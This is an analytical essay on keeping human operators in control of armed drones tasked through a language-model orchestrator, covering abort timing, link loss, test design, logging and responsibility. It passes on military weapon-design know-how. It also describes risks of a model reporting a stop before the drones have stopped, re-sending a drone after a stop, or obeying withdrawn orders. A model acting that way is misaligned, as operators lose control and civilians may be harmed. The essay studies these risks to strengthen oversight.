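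Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the target is a launcher and a family is walking past it, suspending the attack until they have gone may be enough. If the supposed launcher turns out to be a farm lorry, the operator has to cancel.

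The duty to cancel or suspend an attack lasts as long as the attack does. According to Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must also consider changes on the ground. Setting limits at launch is therefore not enough to fulfil the duty. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war describes the duty more broadly, as covering any attack that turns out to be of a prohibited type.

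The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify targets counts against reading the rule narrowly. A narrow reading would let a force reduce its duties by reducing what its operators can see, since nothing new can become apparent to them while the radio link is down. A commander who sends drones where the link often fails knows beforehand that nobody may be able to cancel the attack, and should weigh this when deciding whether to launch it.

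US policy addresses the same problem through design. The Department of Defense directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon system fails. Its definition of failure includes degraded communications and jamming. Together, the two definitions suggest that a weapon is not operator-supervised if nobody can stop it once an enemy jams the link. Such a weapon would not qualify for the exemptions for defensive weapons, which cover only supervised ones. Onboard software that ends the attack when the link drops may not be enough, because the definition refers to what operators can do.

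The directive sets no maximum time for stopping a weapon, so someone has to work out how long an operator would need.

### Sixteen seconds to call off a strike

A drone is 12 seconds from hitting a launcher when a family comes out of the house beside it. The operator can either tell the system to abort or press a dedicated stop control. The times below are assumptions, and testers would have to measure the real ones.

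| Step | Spoken abort | Stop control |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the family | 5 s | 5 s |
| Speak or press | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Interpret the words | 2 s | none |
| Confirm | 4 s | none |
| Transmit | 1 s | 1 s |
| Drone acts | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **16 s** | **7.5 s** |

The weapon hits while the system is still waiting for the operator to confirm the spoken abort, but the stop control works with 4.5 seconds to spare.

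Removing the confirmation cuts the spoken abort to 12 seconds, which is still too late. Also shortening the command to "stop", which takes half a second to say, cuts the total to 9.5 seconds. That is fast enough if the speech software recognises the word the first time, but repeating it and waiting for the software again would use up the remaining 2.5 seconds. With language models as slow as those in TACOS, even the first attempt would be too late.

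A stop command should not need confirmation, because the operator can usually resume an attack stopped by mistake but cannot undo one that went ahead. The exception is an attack on a launcher that is about to fire on a town, where a mistaken stop could also lead to deaths.

Noticing the family takes up two thirds of the time needed to stop the attack with the stop button. An operator who is watching another drone's video and takes 10 seconds to notice them, instead of five, will be too late even with the button. A faster control therefore helps little when one person has to watch several drones attacking at once.

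Neither method works without a link to the drone. If contact drops for 20 seconds just as the family appears, the operator may press the button before the strike, but the signal will not reach the drone until after it.

### A stop control that bypasses the language model

The stop control is faster because it sends a fixed signal that goes to the software controlling each drone's weapon without passing through a language model. The signal also has the same meaning every time, so testers can measure how often it works. Designers could add a spoken version with simple software that detects one distinctive word, but the button should remain because gunfire can drown out speech.

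Designers still have to decide what a stop command should stop. Drones that halt in mid-air are easy to shoot down, and fixed-wing drones cannot halt. A better stop control would break off attacks and block new ones while the autopilot keeps the drone flying. Some attack drones are the weapon, and late in a dive they may be unable to pull out. They could instead steer for empty ground that the commander chose beforehand. The operator's screen should show how long remains before it is too late to divert.

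The orchestrator could also undo the operator's stop command. TACOS replaces failed drones by itself, and an armed system that did the same might mistake a stopped drone for a failed one and send another to finish the strike. The stop signal therefore has to cancel the attack in the orchestrator's plan as well as on the drone, and the cancellation should last until the operator approves a new attack.

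An enemy who could imitate the stop signal could disarm the whole group, so each drone needs to check that the signal comes from its own operator. Stopping every drone at once could also leave friendly troops without protection they were counting on. The operator therefore needs a stop control for each drone as well as one for all of them.

### What the operator should see when the link fails

Armed forces expect to lose contact with their weapons. In describing the missions of small strike teams, NSIN (2025), a Pentagon innovation office, assumes that the teams' links will be denied, degraded, intermittent or limited in a conflict with a comparably strong enemy. Defense Daily reports that the Defense Innovation Unit has sought networks that would let operators redirect drones in real time despite such conditions. Better networks may shorten the interruptions, but an enemy will keep trying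 to cause them.

The guidance for the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge requires software that works with intermittent connectivity, and may eventually require it to run without the cloud. It also requires "realistic representations of communications availability and autonomous behavior" to prevent "false assumptions of control", as quoted by Breaking Defense. This requirement is useful because a tester can check it by cutting the link and asking operators which drones they think they can still command.

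In the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement of the challenge, Donovan says that the human must always have a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. Operators can't have that understanding while the link is down. The display can only show what each drone was doing at last contact, how long ago that was, and its instructions for the meantime. It might read: "Drone four: no contact for 40 seconds. Last position 300 metres from the bridge. No strikes without contact. Returns at 14:20." A map that kept moving the drone's symbol along its expected route would be misleading unless it marked the position as a guess.

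The display should also show whether a stop command has been sent, received by the drone, or carried out. A language model might reply "Stopping all drones" as soon as it sends the command, and many operators would take this to mean that the drones had stopped. The status should come from the drones' signals instead of the model's reply.

### What the drones should do without contact

Even an accurate display does not determine what the drones do until contact returns. The guidance gives a sample order to hold position unless a threat crosses a named line. That exception would still apply if the link failed, but the order does not specify whether the drones may fire when a threat crosses the line or should only move.

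| Default without contact | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can cancel if civilians arrive |
| Loiter nearby | The drone is in place when contact returns | It uses fuel and may be shot down |
| Return | The drone may fly out of the jamming | The target escapes, and the flight path may reveal the unit |
| Let permission to strike expire | No strike relies on an old judgment | The time limit may be badly chosen |

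The best argument for continuing is that an enemy could otherwise protect every launcher with a cheap jammer, including those firing at a town. This argument is compatible with the directive, under which reducing the risk of failure does not mean never engaging targets. Continuing is easiest to defend when the target is isolated and the weapon is seconds away, because little can change in that time. It is much harder to defend near the village, where people may walk into the area at any moment.

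Expiry works well with loitering and returning because it limits how long a permission lasts but doesn't determine where the drone flies. In the valley, permission to strike could lapse after a set time without contact. The drone would then loiter until its fuel ran low before returning.

The commander could base the time limit on a permission to strike on how quickly people could reach the area the weapon would affect. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 170 metres in two minutes. If the last image showed nobody within 200 metres of that area, a two-minute permission would leave a small margin for people on foot. A lorry at 60 km/h covers 200 metres in 12 seconds, so permission to strike beside a road would have to be far shorter. A time limit set this way would not protect anyone the camera missed, such as people inside a house.

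A short limit also requires the operator to keep renewing permission while the link works, and frequent renewals could become as routine as other approval prompts. The drone should track the time limit itself, using conventional software, so that a failure of the radio or the language model cannot extend a permission.

### Weapons that operators can already redirect

Operators can already redirect or abort some weapons in flight. The American Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile can receive a new target by satellite, or circle while it waits for one. Retargeting requires the satellite link and enough fuel to reach the new target. Some versions of the Israeli Spike missile send video back through a fibre-optic cable, and the operator can shift the aim or steer the missile away. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, but the cable can break and its length limits the missile's range.

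Smaller attack drones offer a "wave-off", the industry's term for calling off an attack in flight. The operator of an American Switchblade can break off an attack and look for another target, but only while the radio link works and before the drone's short battery life runs out. Israel's larger Harop can abandon a dive and go back to circling, but it also needs a working link. The crew aiming the laser for a laser-guided bomb can sometimes move the spot to open ground, but the bomb can turn only so far in its last seconds.

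These weapons show that calling off an attack in flight is practical. They are weaker evidence that it would be practical with conversational tasking, because their operators usually follow one weapon at a time and use controls with fixed meanings. An operator commanding eight drones by voice may have neither advantage.

### What "stop" and "instead" leave open

An operator orders the drones to destroy launchers anywhere in the valley, keep 500 metres from the houses, and make no more than four strikes. After the first strike, the operator says, "Search west of the bridge instead." The new order changes the area but leaves unclear whether the drones must still keep away from the houses, and whether they may now make three more strikes or four.

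"Stop" is just as incomplete, and the system cannot tell which drone the operator is watching unless it has equipment for that.

Fixed rules could settle most of these cases. A "stop" command that did not name an attack would end all of them. A new goal would replace the old one, and the count of strikes would carry over to it. Limits would stay in force until the operator removed them by name. These rules favour the mistake that is easier to correct, because the operator can restart an attack that was stopped unnecessarily, but someone may die if the system fails to stop one.

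Keeping every limit can also block a strike the operator now wants. The operator may have banned strikes on the north bank because friendly troops were there, then forgotten the ban after the troops left. A launcher on that bank could keep firing while the operator tried to find out why the drones were not attacking it. The screen should therefore list all the limits in force. The system also has to apply these rules correctly, and research on language models gives reason to doubt that a model would do so by itself.

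### Orders that arrive in pieces

Models often do worse when they receive a task over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A simulated user gave 15 models either the whole instruction at once or one piece at a time. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the instructions came in pieces.

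The task closest to commanding drones was turning requests into commands for other software. GPT-4.1 succeeded 94.7 percent of the time when it received the whole instruction at once and 62.9 percent when the instruction was split across several messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 percent. Both models did at least as well as with the original instruction when they received all the pieces in a single message, so the drop was not caused by information lost in the splitting.

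The models guessed at missing details early, proposed a solution too soon, and kept relying on it even after the user supplied those details. They also gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation, where an operator might mention the village. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, which is another reason not to rely on a successful rehearsal.

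Newer models have improved a little on these older ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the accuracy loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward. Laban suspected that accuracy would drop more steeply when users changed their minds.

### Orders that change

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user added or corrected details, or switched to a related task. Each conversation ended with a request that had a known right answer. On school maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99 percent when it received the problem in one message and 80.5 percent after six changes.

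The kind of change made a large difference. GPT 5.5 scored 97 percent after two corrections of detail, but 87.5 percent after two switches of task. Moving the search west of the bridge resembles a correction, so a model might handle it well. Switching from searching for launchers to protecting a convoy is a change of task and needs more care. The losses also varied by subject. On software repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86 to 84 percent.

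Models also follow limits less accurately when the limits accumulate over a long conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations. Accuracy fell by an average of 38 percent when the models received three rules at the start, and by 63 percent when they received the rules one by one. When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level but then declined faster.

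However, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the conversation made no detectable difference between four and ten turns. Models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The difficulty came from the number of rules. With three rules, most models' success rate was only about a third of what it was with one. Many of the rules concerned odd details of format, such as how often a word must appear, so the rates are weak evidence of how well models would follow a rule like "keep 500 metres away". The two studies may both be right if forgetting becomes serious only in conversations longer than ten turns. For a weapon, they support setting few limits and having conventional software enforce them.

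### Orders that the operator withdraws

A model may also keep following an order after the operator has cancelled it. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, asked models to include extra functions in a program and then withdrew one of the requests. A small model still included the withdrawn function about 1 percent of the time when there were two requests and 40 percent of the time when there were eight. Two stronger models never did in about 600 attempts each. That last result is reassuring for systems that can reach a large model, but a drone that has lost contact may have only a small one on board.

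The small model sometimes wrote the function next to a comment saying the function had been removed. An orchestrator could likewise report "north bank target cancelled" and still send a drone there.

A model can list the current rules accurately and still not follow them. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) trained a small model to summarise which of the user's rules were in force. Its summaries were correct in 92 percent of turns, but it obeyed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before the training. Further training on examples of this mistake brought the rate below its original level. A readback of the current order therefore helps testers find out what the model has recorded, but they also have to compare the readback with what the drones do.

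### Restating the whole order

These studies suggest replacing the order after each change instead of adding to it. Laban and colleagues tried several ways of repeating instructions to GPT-4o on four of their six tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 90.9 |
| In pieces, with everything repeated once at the end | 76.6 |
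| In pieces, with everything so far repeated each time | 65.3 |
| In pieces, without repetition | 59.1 |

Repetition helped, but a complete list worked much better in a new conversation than at the end of an old one. The model's earlier replies may partly explain this. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing one of the model's replies at a time with "Acknowledged". In 64 percent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. Across all conversations, replacing the earlier replies helped only slightly on average, so old replies do not always do harm.

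For the valley, conventional software could keep the order as a short list, update only the items the operator changes, and give the updated list to the model in a new conversation.

| Item | First order | After "search west of the bridge instead" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Rocket launchers | Rocket launchers |
| Area | Whole valley | West of the bridge |
| Distance from houses | 500 m | 500 m |
| Strikes left | 4 | 3 |
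| End | 14:30 | 14:30 |

The operator can see that the limit near the houses still applies and that three strikes remain. When software compiled the current requests in this way, Zhu's small model never followed a withdrawn request in 2,968 attempts, but the test software could not read 7 to 11 percent of the model's programs. An orchestrator would have to reject such output and try again, which takes time.

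The list should contain only what is in force. A small model followed withdrawn rules 38 percent of the time when Varshney and Yadav included them under a heading that told it not to follow them, and 15 percent of the time when they left the rules out. Zhu found that a one-sentence note about a withdrawal helped, so mentioning a cancelled order may not always be harmful, but leaving it out seems safer. The list should still include a ban on attacking a particular vehicle, because that ban is in force. Software that blocks strikes on the vehicle would protect it better than a reminder to the model.

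Restating an order also takes time. If the operator needs 20 seconds to check each new version, ten changes in half an hour take more than three minutes. This delay is acceptable for amendments, but an abort must take effect without it. During the check, the drones might carry out a strike under the old order. A change to the target or area should therefore suspend attacks until the operator approves the new list, even though a launcher may sometimes escape.

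Starting a new conversation also discards any information that doesn't fit in the list. If the operator mentioned ten minutes earlier that families were sheltering in a barn, the model will no longer have that information. The operator could mark the barn on the map as a no-strike area, which conventional software would then enforce even when the orders change.

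## Testing whether the operator was in control

Marking the barn protects the families only if the operator remembers to do it and the software acts on the mark. Someone has to check that the operator and the software work together before a unit relies on them. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, the Department of Defense directive requires officials to verify before fielding that the interface, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment, but it doesn't describe the demonstration. If the drones destroy the right vehicle after an operator gives an order, the evaluator learns little, because the same thing would happen if the operator approved every request without looking. A useful trial has to introduce problems and record whether the operator notices them.

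Nobody appears to have published such a trial of an armed conversational system, though armed forces may have run some in secret. The nearest civilian studies did not test how well operators stay in control. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robots watched clips of drones carrying out tasks. One group preferred a language-model system to a conventional ground station in all three categories of task, but nobody in the study had to command a drone or catch a mistake. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports 255 simulated missions directed in ordinary language, but it had no human participants, and its suggested effects on operators remain hypotheses. Eumi and colleagues also left comparisons with existing interfaces to future work.

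### Setting up the mission

An evaluator could run the valley mission in a simulator, with operators from the units that will use the system. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) tested 31 people, mostly students, for about two hours each. This approach is reasonable for improving a tablet display, but a weapon trial needs people who have finished normal training, including some with weeks of practice. These experienced operators may predict the system better than beginners do, but they may also have stopped checking it.

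The trial should begin with planning. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. A trial that began with the drones already in the air could fail a system whose commander had sensibly made most decisions beforehand. The operator therefore starts by writing down what they intend, so that it can be compared with the system's plan.

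The mission should then run at a realistic speed, including long periods when nothing happens. The directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", so a second team should play the rocket crews, disguise lorries and jam the radio. Some of the jamming should begin just after the system has asked a question or the operator has approved a strike.

### Planting errors and surprises

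Tests should model errors in interpretation on ones that real systems make. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) tested five language models on 50 commands each for an industrial machine. The most common mistake was carrying out a command wrongly, usually by dropping a minus sign, and three times a model carried out a command twice. Over the valley, a dropped minus sign could send a drone in the opposite direction, and a repeated command could send two weapons where the operator wanted one.

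The evaluator should also falsify some of the sensor data. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) found that a language model given false instrument readings acts on them instead of correcting them. If the recognition software labels a lorry as a launcher, the operator may be the only part of the system able to catch the error.

Accurate reports must outnumber false ones, or operators will look for errors in a way they would not on a real mission. Two errors in a half-hour mission may be enough, and some missions should have none. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) describes a simple version of this design, in which 129 students each used one of four display formats to review ten explanations of school maths problems, some with planted errors.

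Some errors should appear in several places at once, like the lorry that three checks misidentified as a launcher. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

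The test mission should include surprises that call for an abort, such as a family leaving a house or a crew surrendering. The evaluator should vary how long the operator has to abort before the weapon hits.

### What to measure

Each of the five questions about control then has a test:

| Question about | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Freeze the mission and ask what will happen next | Share of predictions that are right |
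| Interpretation | Plant differences between the intended and actual plan | Share the operator catches |
| Refusal | Propose bad strikes, then replay decisions with the opposite answer | Share refused, and share of replays with a different outcome |
| Intervention | Introduce a reason to abort | Share of aborts that arrive in time |
| Responsibility | Give the log to an officer who did not watch | Whether the officer can establish who decided what, and what they knew |

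An operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the evaluator must also count the sound proposals the operator rejects. The evaluator must separately count errors that nothing on the display could reveal, because missing them is a failure of the design.

To measure prediction, the evaluator can freeze the mission, as in *FleetScape*, and ask the operator, for example, where drone four will be in a minute and whether any drone could fire before then without approval. The evaluator then resumes the simulation to get the correct answers. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) supports including this measure because it found that perceiving the situation and predicting how it would develop were both key to how well people did the task.

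An operator's predictions can fail because the operator has lost track or because the system is erratic. Replaying the next minute ten times distinguishes the two causes. If drone four flies to the village in six replays and stays put in the other four, even a perfectly informed operator could be right only about 60 percent of the time, and more training would not help.

Asking operators how aware they felt is no substitute for measuring their awareness. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, notes that human-centred measures rely heavily on subjective assessments. In *FleetScape*, pilots' ratings of their own awareness clearly fell as their ratings of workload rose. Their measured awareness of the mission showed no such simple pattern as the number of drones increased from 5 to 15.

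Testers should time an abort from when the family appears, not when the operator notices them, until the drone breaks off. Suppose operators abort in time in 19 of 20 cases with 30 seconds' warning, 12 of 20 with 15 seconds and 2 of 20 with eight. A commander could use those results to decide where operators can realistically prevent harm and where the mission must rely on limits set before launch. Testers should report cases with the link down in a separate row, since including them would hide how well operators perform with a working link.

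To test whether a decision affected the outcome, the evaluator saves the simulation just before it, reverses the operator's answer and continues the mission. If the outcome changes for 70 of 100 decisions, the operator did not control the outcome of the other 30. In those cases, the answer may have arrived after the weapon hit, or the orchestrator may have sent another drone to do the same thing. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the evaluator should replay each decision several times with each answer to avoid mistaking random variation for the operator's influence.

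A high score here is necessary but not enough, because an operator who approves strikes without looking could still have a decisive effect on each one. The evaluator should also reverse some planning decisions, such as the distance from the houses, because a commander may have controlled the result through them.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The prediction and abort measures fit this definition well. It doesn't cover whether the system understood the order, so a trial based on it alone would miss the problem specific to conversational tasking. The memorandum also called for standard test methods within 120 days, but the methods may stay classified.

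### Comparing conversation with a map and menus

A score of 70 percent for catching errors means little without a comparison. The evaluator should also run the mission with operators giving orders through a map and menus, using the same drones and recognition software. Half of the operators should use the conversational system first and half the map first, so that practice does not favour either system. The two versions of the mission should be equally hard but have errors in different places.

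Both displays should also word facts the same way. Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests that an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to a one-in-twenty chance that it is not. If the two displays worded such a fact differently, the evaluator could mistake an effect of wording for an effect of conversation.

The share of errors caught can be misleading because menus prevent some errors. Suppose the conversational system makes 20 mistakes and operators catch 15, while the map system makes eight and operators catch four. Operators catch a larger share with the conversational system (75 percent against 50), but more mistakes get through (five against four). The trial therefore also needs missions without planted errors, to count the mistakes each system makes by itself. It should also compare speed, since a slower interface may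 give a launcher time to fire on a town.

### How many missions are enough

Before the trial, the evaluator has to define what counts as a failure. The directive's term "unintended engagement" is a good starting point. It means using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and it includes unacceptable harm to others nearby.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent. The chance of completing 300 independent missions without a failure is then

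0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percent

If 300 missions produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of missions.

| Missions without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Operator time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 150 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours |

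With one failure, the evaluator would need 473 missions to support the same 1 percent limit. A small test can therefore make a system look more reliable than it is. In the test with industrial machines, GPT-5 carried out 48 of 50 commands correctly, an observed error rate of 4 percent. At the same confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 12 percent.

The missions also have to be independent. If ten operators fly 30 missions each, one careless operator could account for many of the failures, so the trial provides less evidence than 300 missions flown by 300 people. With even a 0.1 correlation between one operator's missions, the 300 count as roughly 77 independent missions, and a trial without failures would support an upper limit of only about 4 percent on the failure rate. Using more operators for fewer missions each helps, but requires training more people.

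Comparing two interfaces also takes many planted errors. If operators catch 70 percent of errors with one interface and 50 percent with the other, an evaluator needs about 93 planted errors per interface to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 70 and 60 percent, the evaluator needs about 356 per interface, which is 178 missions at two errors per mission. Correlation between the same operator's missions could raise or lower that number, depending on the study design.

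A commander needs separate figures for the dangerous cases, as with KnowNo's success rate, so enough of the missions have to take place near the village to produce them.

### When the software changes

Replacing the model or adding a few lines to its instructions can invalidate a trial's results, even if the screen looks the same.

The directive requires appropriate testing of any changes made after initial operational testing, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must identify any new "operating states" and test each new or revised one. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need further operational testing. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, even though those weapons are exempt from senior review.

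This language suits software with a fixed list of states, such as searching, tracking and attacking. With a new language model, the list could stay the same, but the system could start an attack in response to words that the old model treated as a question. A cautious test officer would count that as a changed transition, but a developer could argue that the states and the permitted moves between them are the same.

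Repeating 300 missions after every update is unrealistic, especially as the directive also calls for algorithms that developers can reprogram rapidly. A sensible compromise is to save every order from the first trial and automatically run thousands of variations through the new version. If the plans or reports differ in ways that affect the use of force, operators repeat those missions. If a new model writes longer and more confident reports, they should also repeat the planted-error missions, because automated tests cannot show how people will respond.

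The armed force also has to know when a system has changed. The White House memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone still has to decide whether one new sentence in a prompt counts as a material change. For a weapon, it would be safer to assume that it does until a test shows otherwise.

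### Objections to trials

Ramos describes a platoon that was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had already taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. No simulator can reproduce those conditions. An evaluator can add noise and keep operators awake, but can't make them fear being killed. This is a serious objection to treating a pass as proof of control in combat, but a weaker one to acting on a fail, because operators who miss errors when they are safe and rested will probably not catch more of them under fire.

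People also tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching, so a pass is again less informative than a fail. The testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study knew they were being evaluated and still missed most of the dangerous commands. Units could reduce this effect by planting errors in ordinary exercises over several months, after telling operators that this will happen but not when. They should never do this on live missions, where a false report could kill someone.

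The last objection is that people will learn to beat the test. A supplier who knows which errors to expect can train the model on them, and a unit can coach its operators. If a weapon needs a 90 percent score to pass, evaluators may also feel pressure to plant obvious errors. New errors for each trial and evaluators independent of the supplier would help. The evaluators should not leave the scoring to another language model. The *LLM-Agnostic* drone interface paper used language models to check its work, and it acknowledges that those checkers may share the weakness it found in the models under test.

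### What a log must record

Because trials cannot reproduce combat, investigators will need good records of real missions. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not list what to record. For a conversational system, the log needs at least the operator's words, the system's interpretation, what it displayed or said, and the time of each. A strike in the valley might produce this record:

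| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:05:10 | Operator says, "Take the launcher on the north bank" |
| 14:05:13 | System interprets this as vehicle 7, one weapon |
| 14:05:14 | Screen shows vehicle 7 in an image 90 seconds old, with nobody nearby |
| 14:05:16 | Operator says, "Yes" |
| 14:05:40 | Drone's camera records three people; link is down, so the screen does not change |
| 14:05:52 | Weapon hits |

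The operator deserves criticism for approving a strike in two seconds using an old image, but the operator never saw the three people. If the log did not record what the display showed and the state of the link, an investigator would find that the system had an image of them 12 seconds before impact and might conclude that the operator had ignored it.

The log should keep the original audio as well as the transcript, since the transcript may contain the mistake. It should also include the versions of the model and its instructions, the limits in force, and the model's actual outputs, because running the same model again may produce a different plan. Asking the model afterwards why it chose vehicle 7 would produce new text, not a record of what happened. Clocks on the drones and the control station must agree to within a fraction of a second. An attack drone destroys its own memory when it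 hits, so it should send its records to another drone before impact if it can.

### The moral crumple zone

An incomplete log makes it easier to blame the operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for cases where people hold someone responsible despite that person's limited control over an automated system. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

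One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and over a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, although it also found systemic problems.

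Elish does not deny that the operators made matters worse, but objects to blaming only them when designers had left important information off the display and managers had tolerated for weeks the clogged pipe that helped start the accident. An operator who approves 200 requests in a shift could be in the same position. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the danger arises when a system is designed so that a person must make a decision without enough time or information.

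A trial can show, before anyone is killed, whether operators can stop an attack in the time they have. Suppose operators given eight seconds' warning stopped only 2 of 20 attacks. If the force later blames an operator for failing to stop an attack with the same warning, it does so knowing that operators rarely managed this in the trial. Investigators should therefore receive the trial results along with the log.

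The idea can also become an excuse. An operator who didn't look, despite having two minutes, a working link and clear video, had a real chance to prevent the strike. A bad result also doesn't prove that the operator lacked control. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision to fire and the responsibility for it were Ramos's own.

### Can anyone be responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with some weapons there may be nobody to blame fairly. The argument has four steps:

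1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a weapon chooses its targets in ways that its programmers and commander could neither predict nor control, it is unfair to hold them responsible for its choices.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Critics reject different steps. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), disputes the second. He argues that armed forces already divide responsibility along a chain of command and restrict what each subordinate may do, so the people who build a weapon, authorise it and set its limits can each answer for their part. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), hold that the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk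 fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design.

Schulzke's reply works well for most of the drones' errors over the valley. When the drones mistake a lorry for a launcher, different people chose the recognition software, approved it for use near a village and gave the order. The difficulty is usually that each knew only part of the system. Testing reduces it, because a commander who has read that the software confuses lorries with launchers cannot later call the mistake unforeseeable.

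Trials will not reveal every failure, since even 300 flawless missions are compatible with a failure rate just under 1 percent. A commander who uses the weapon can be held responsible for accepting that risk, but accepting it is not the same as choosing to kill the particular people who die. Simpson and Müller could accept such deaths if the risk were low enough and fairly shared, but Sparrow could not accept them if nobody could fairly be held responsible.
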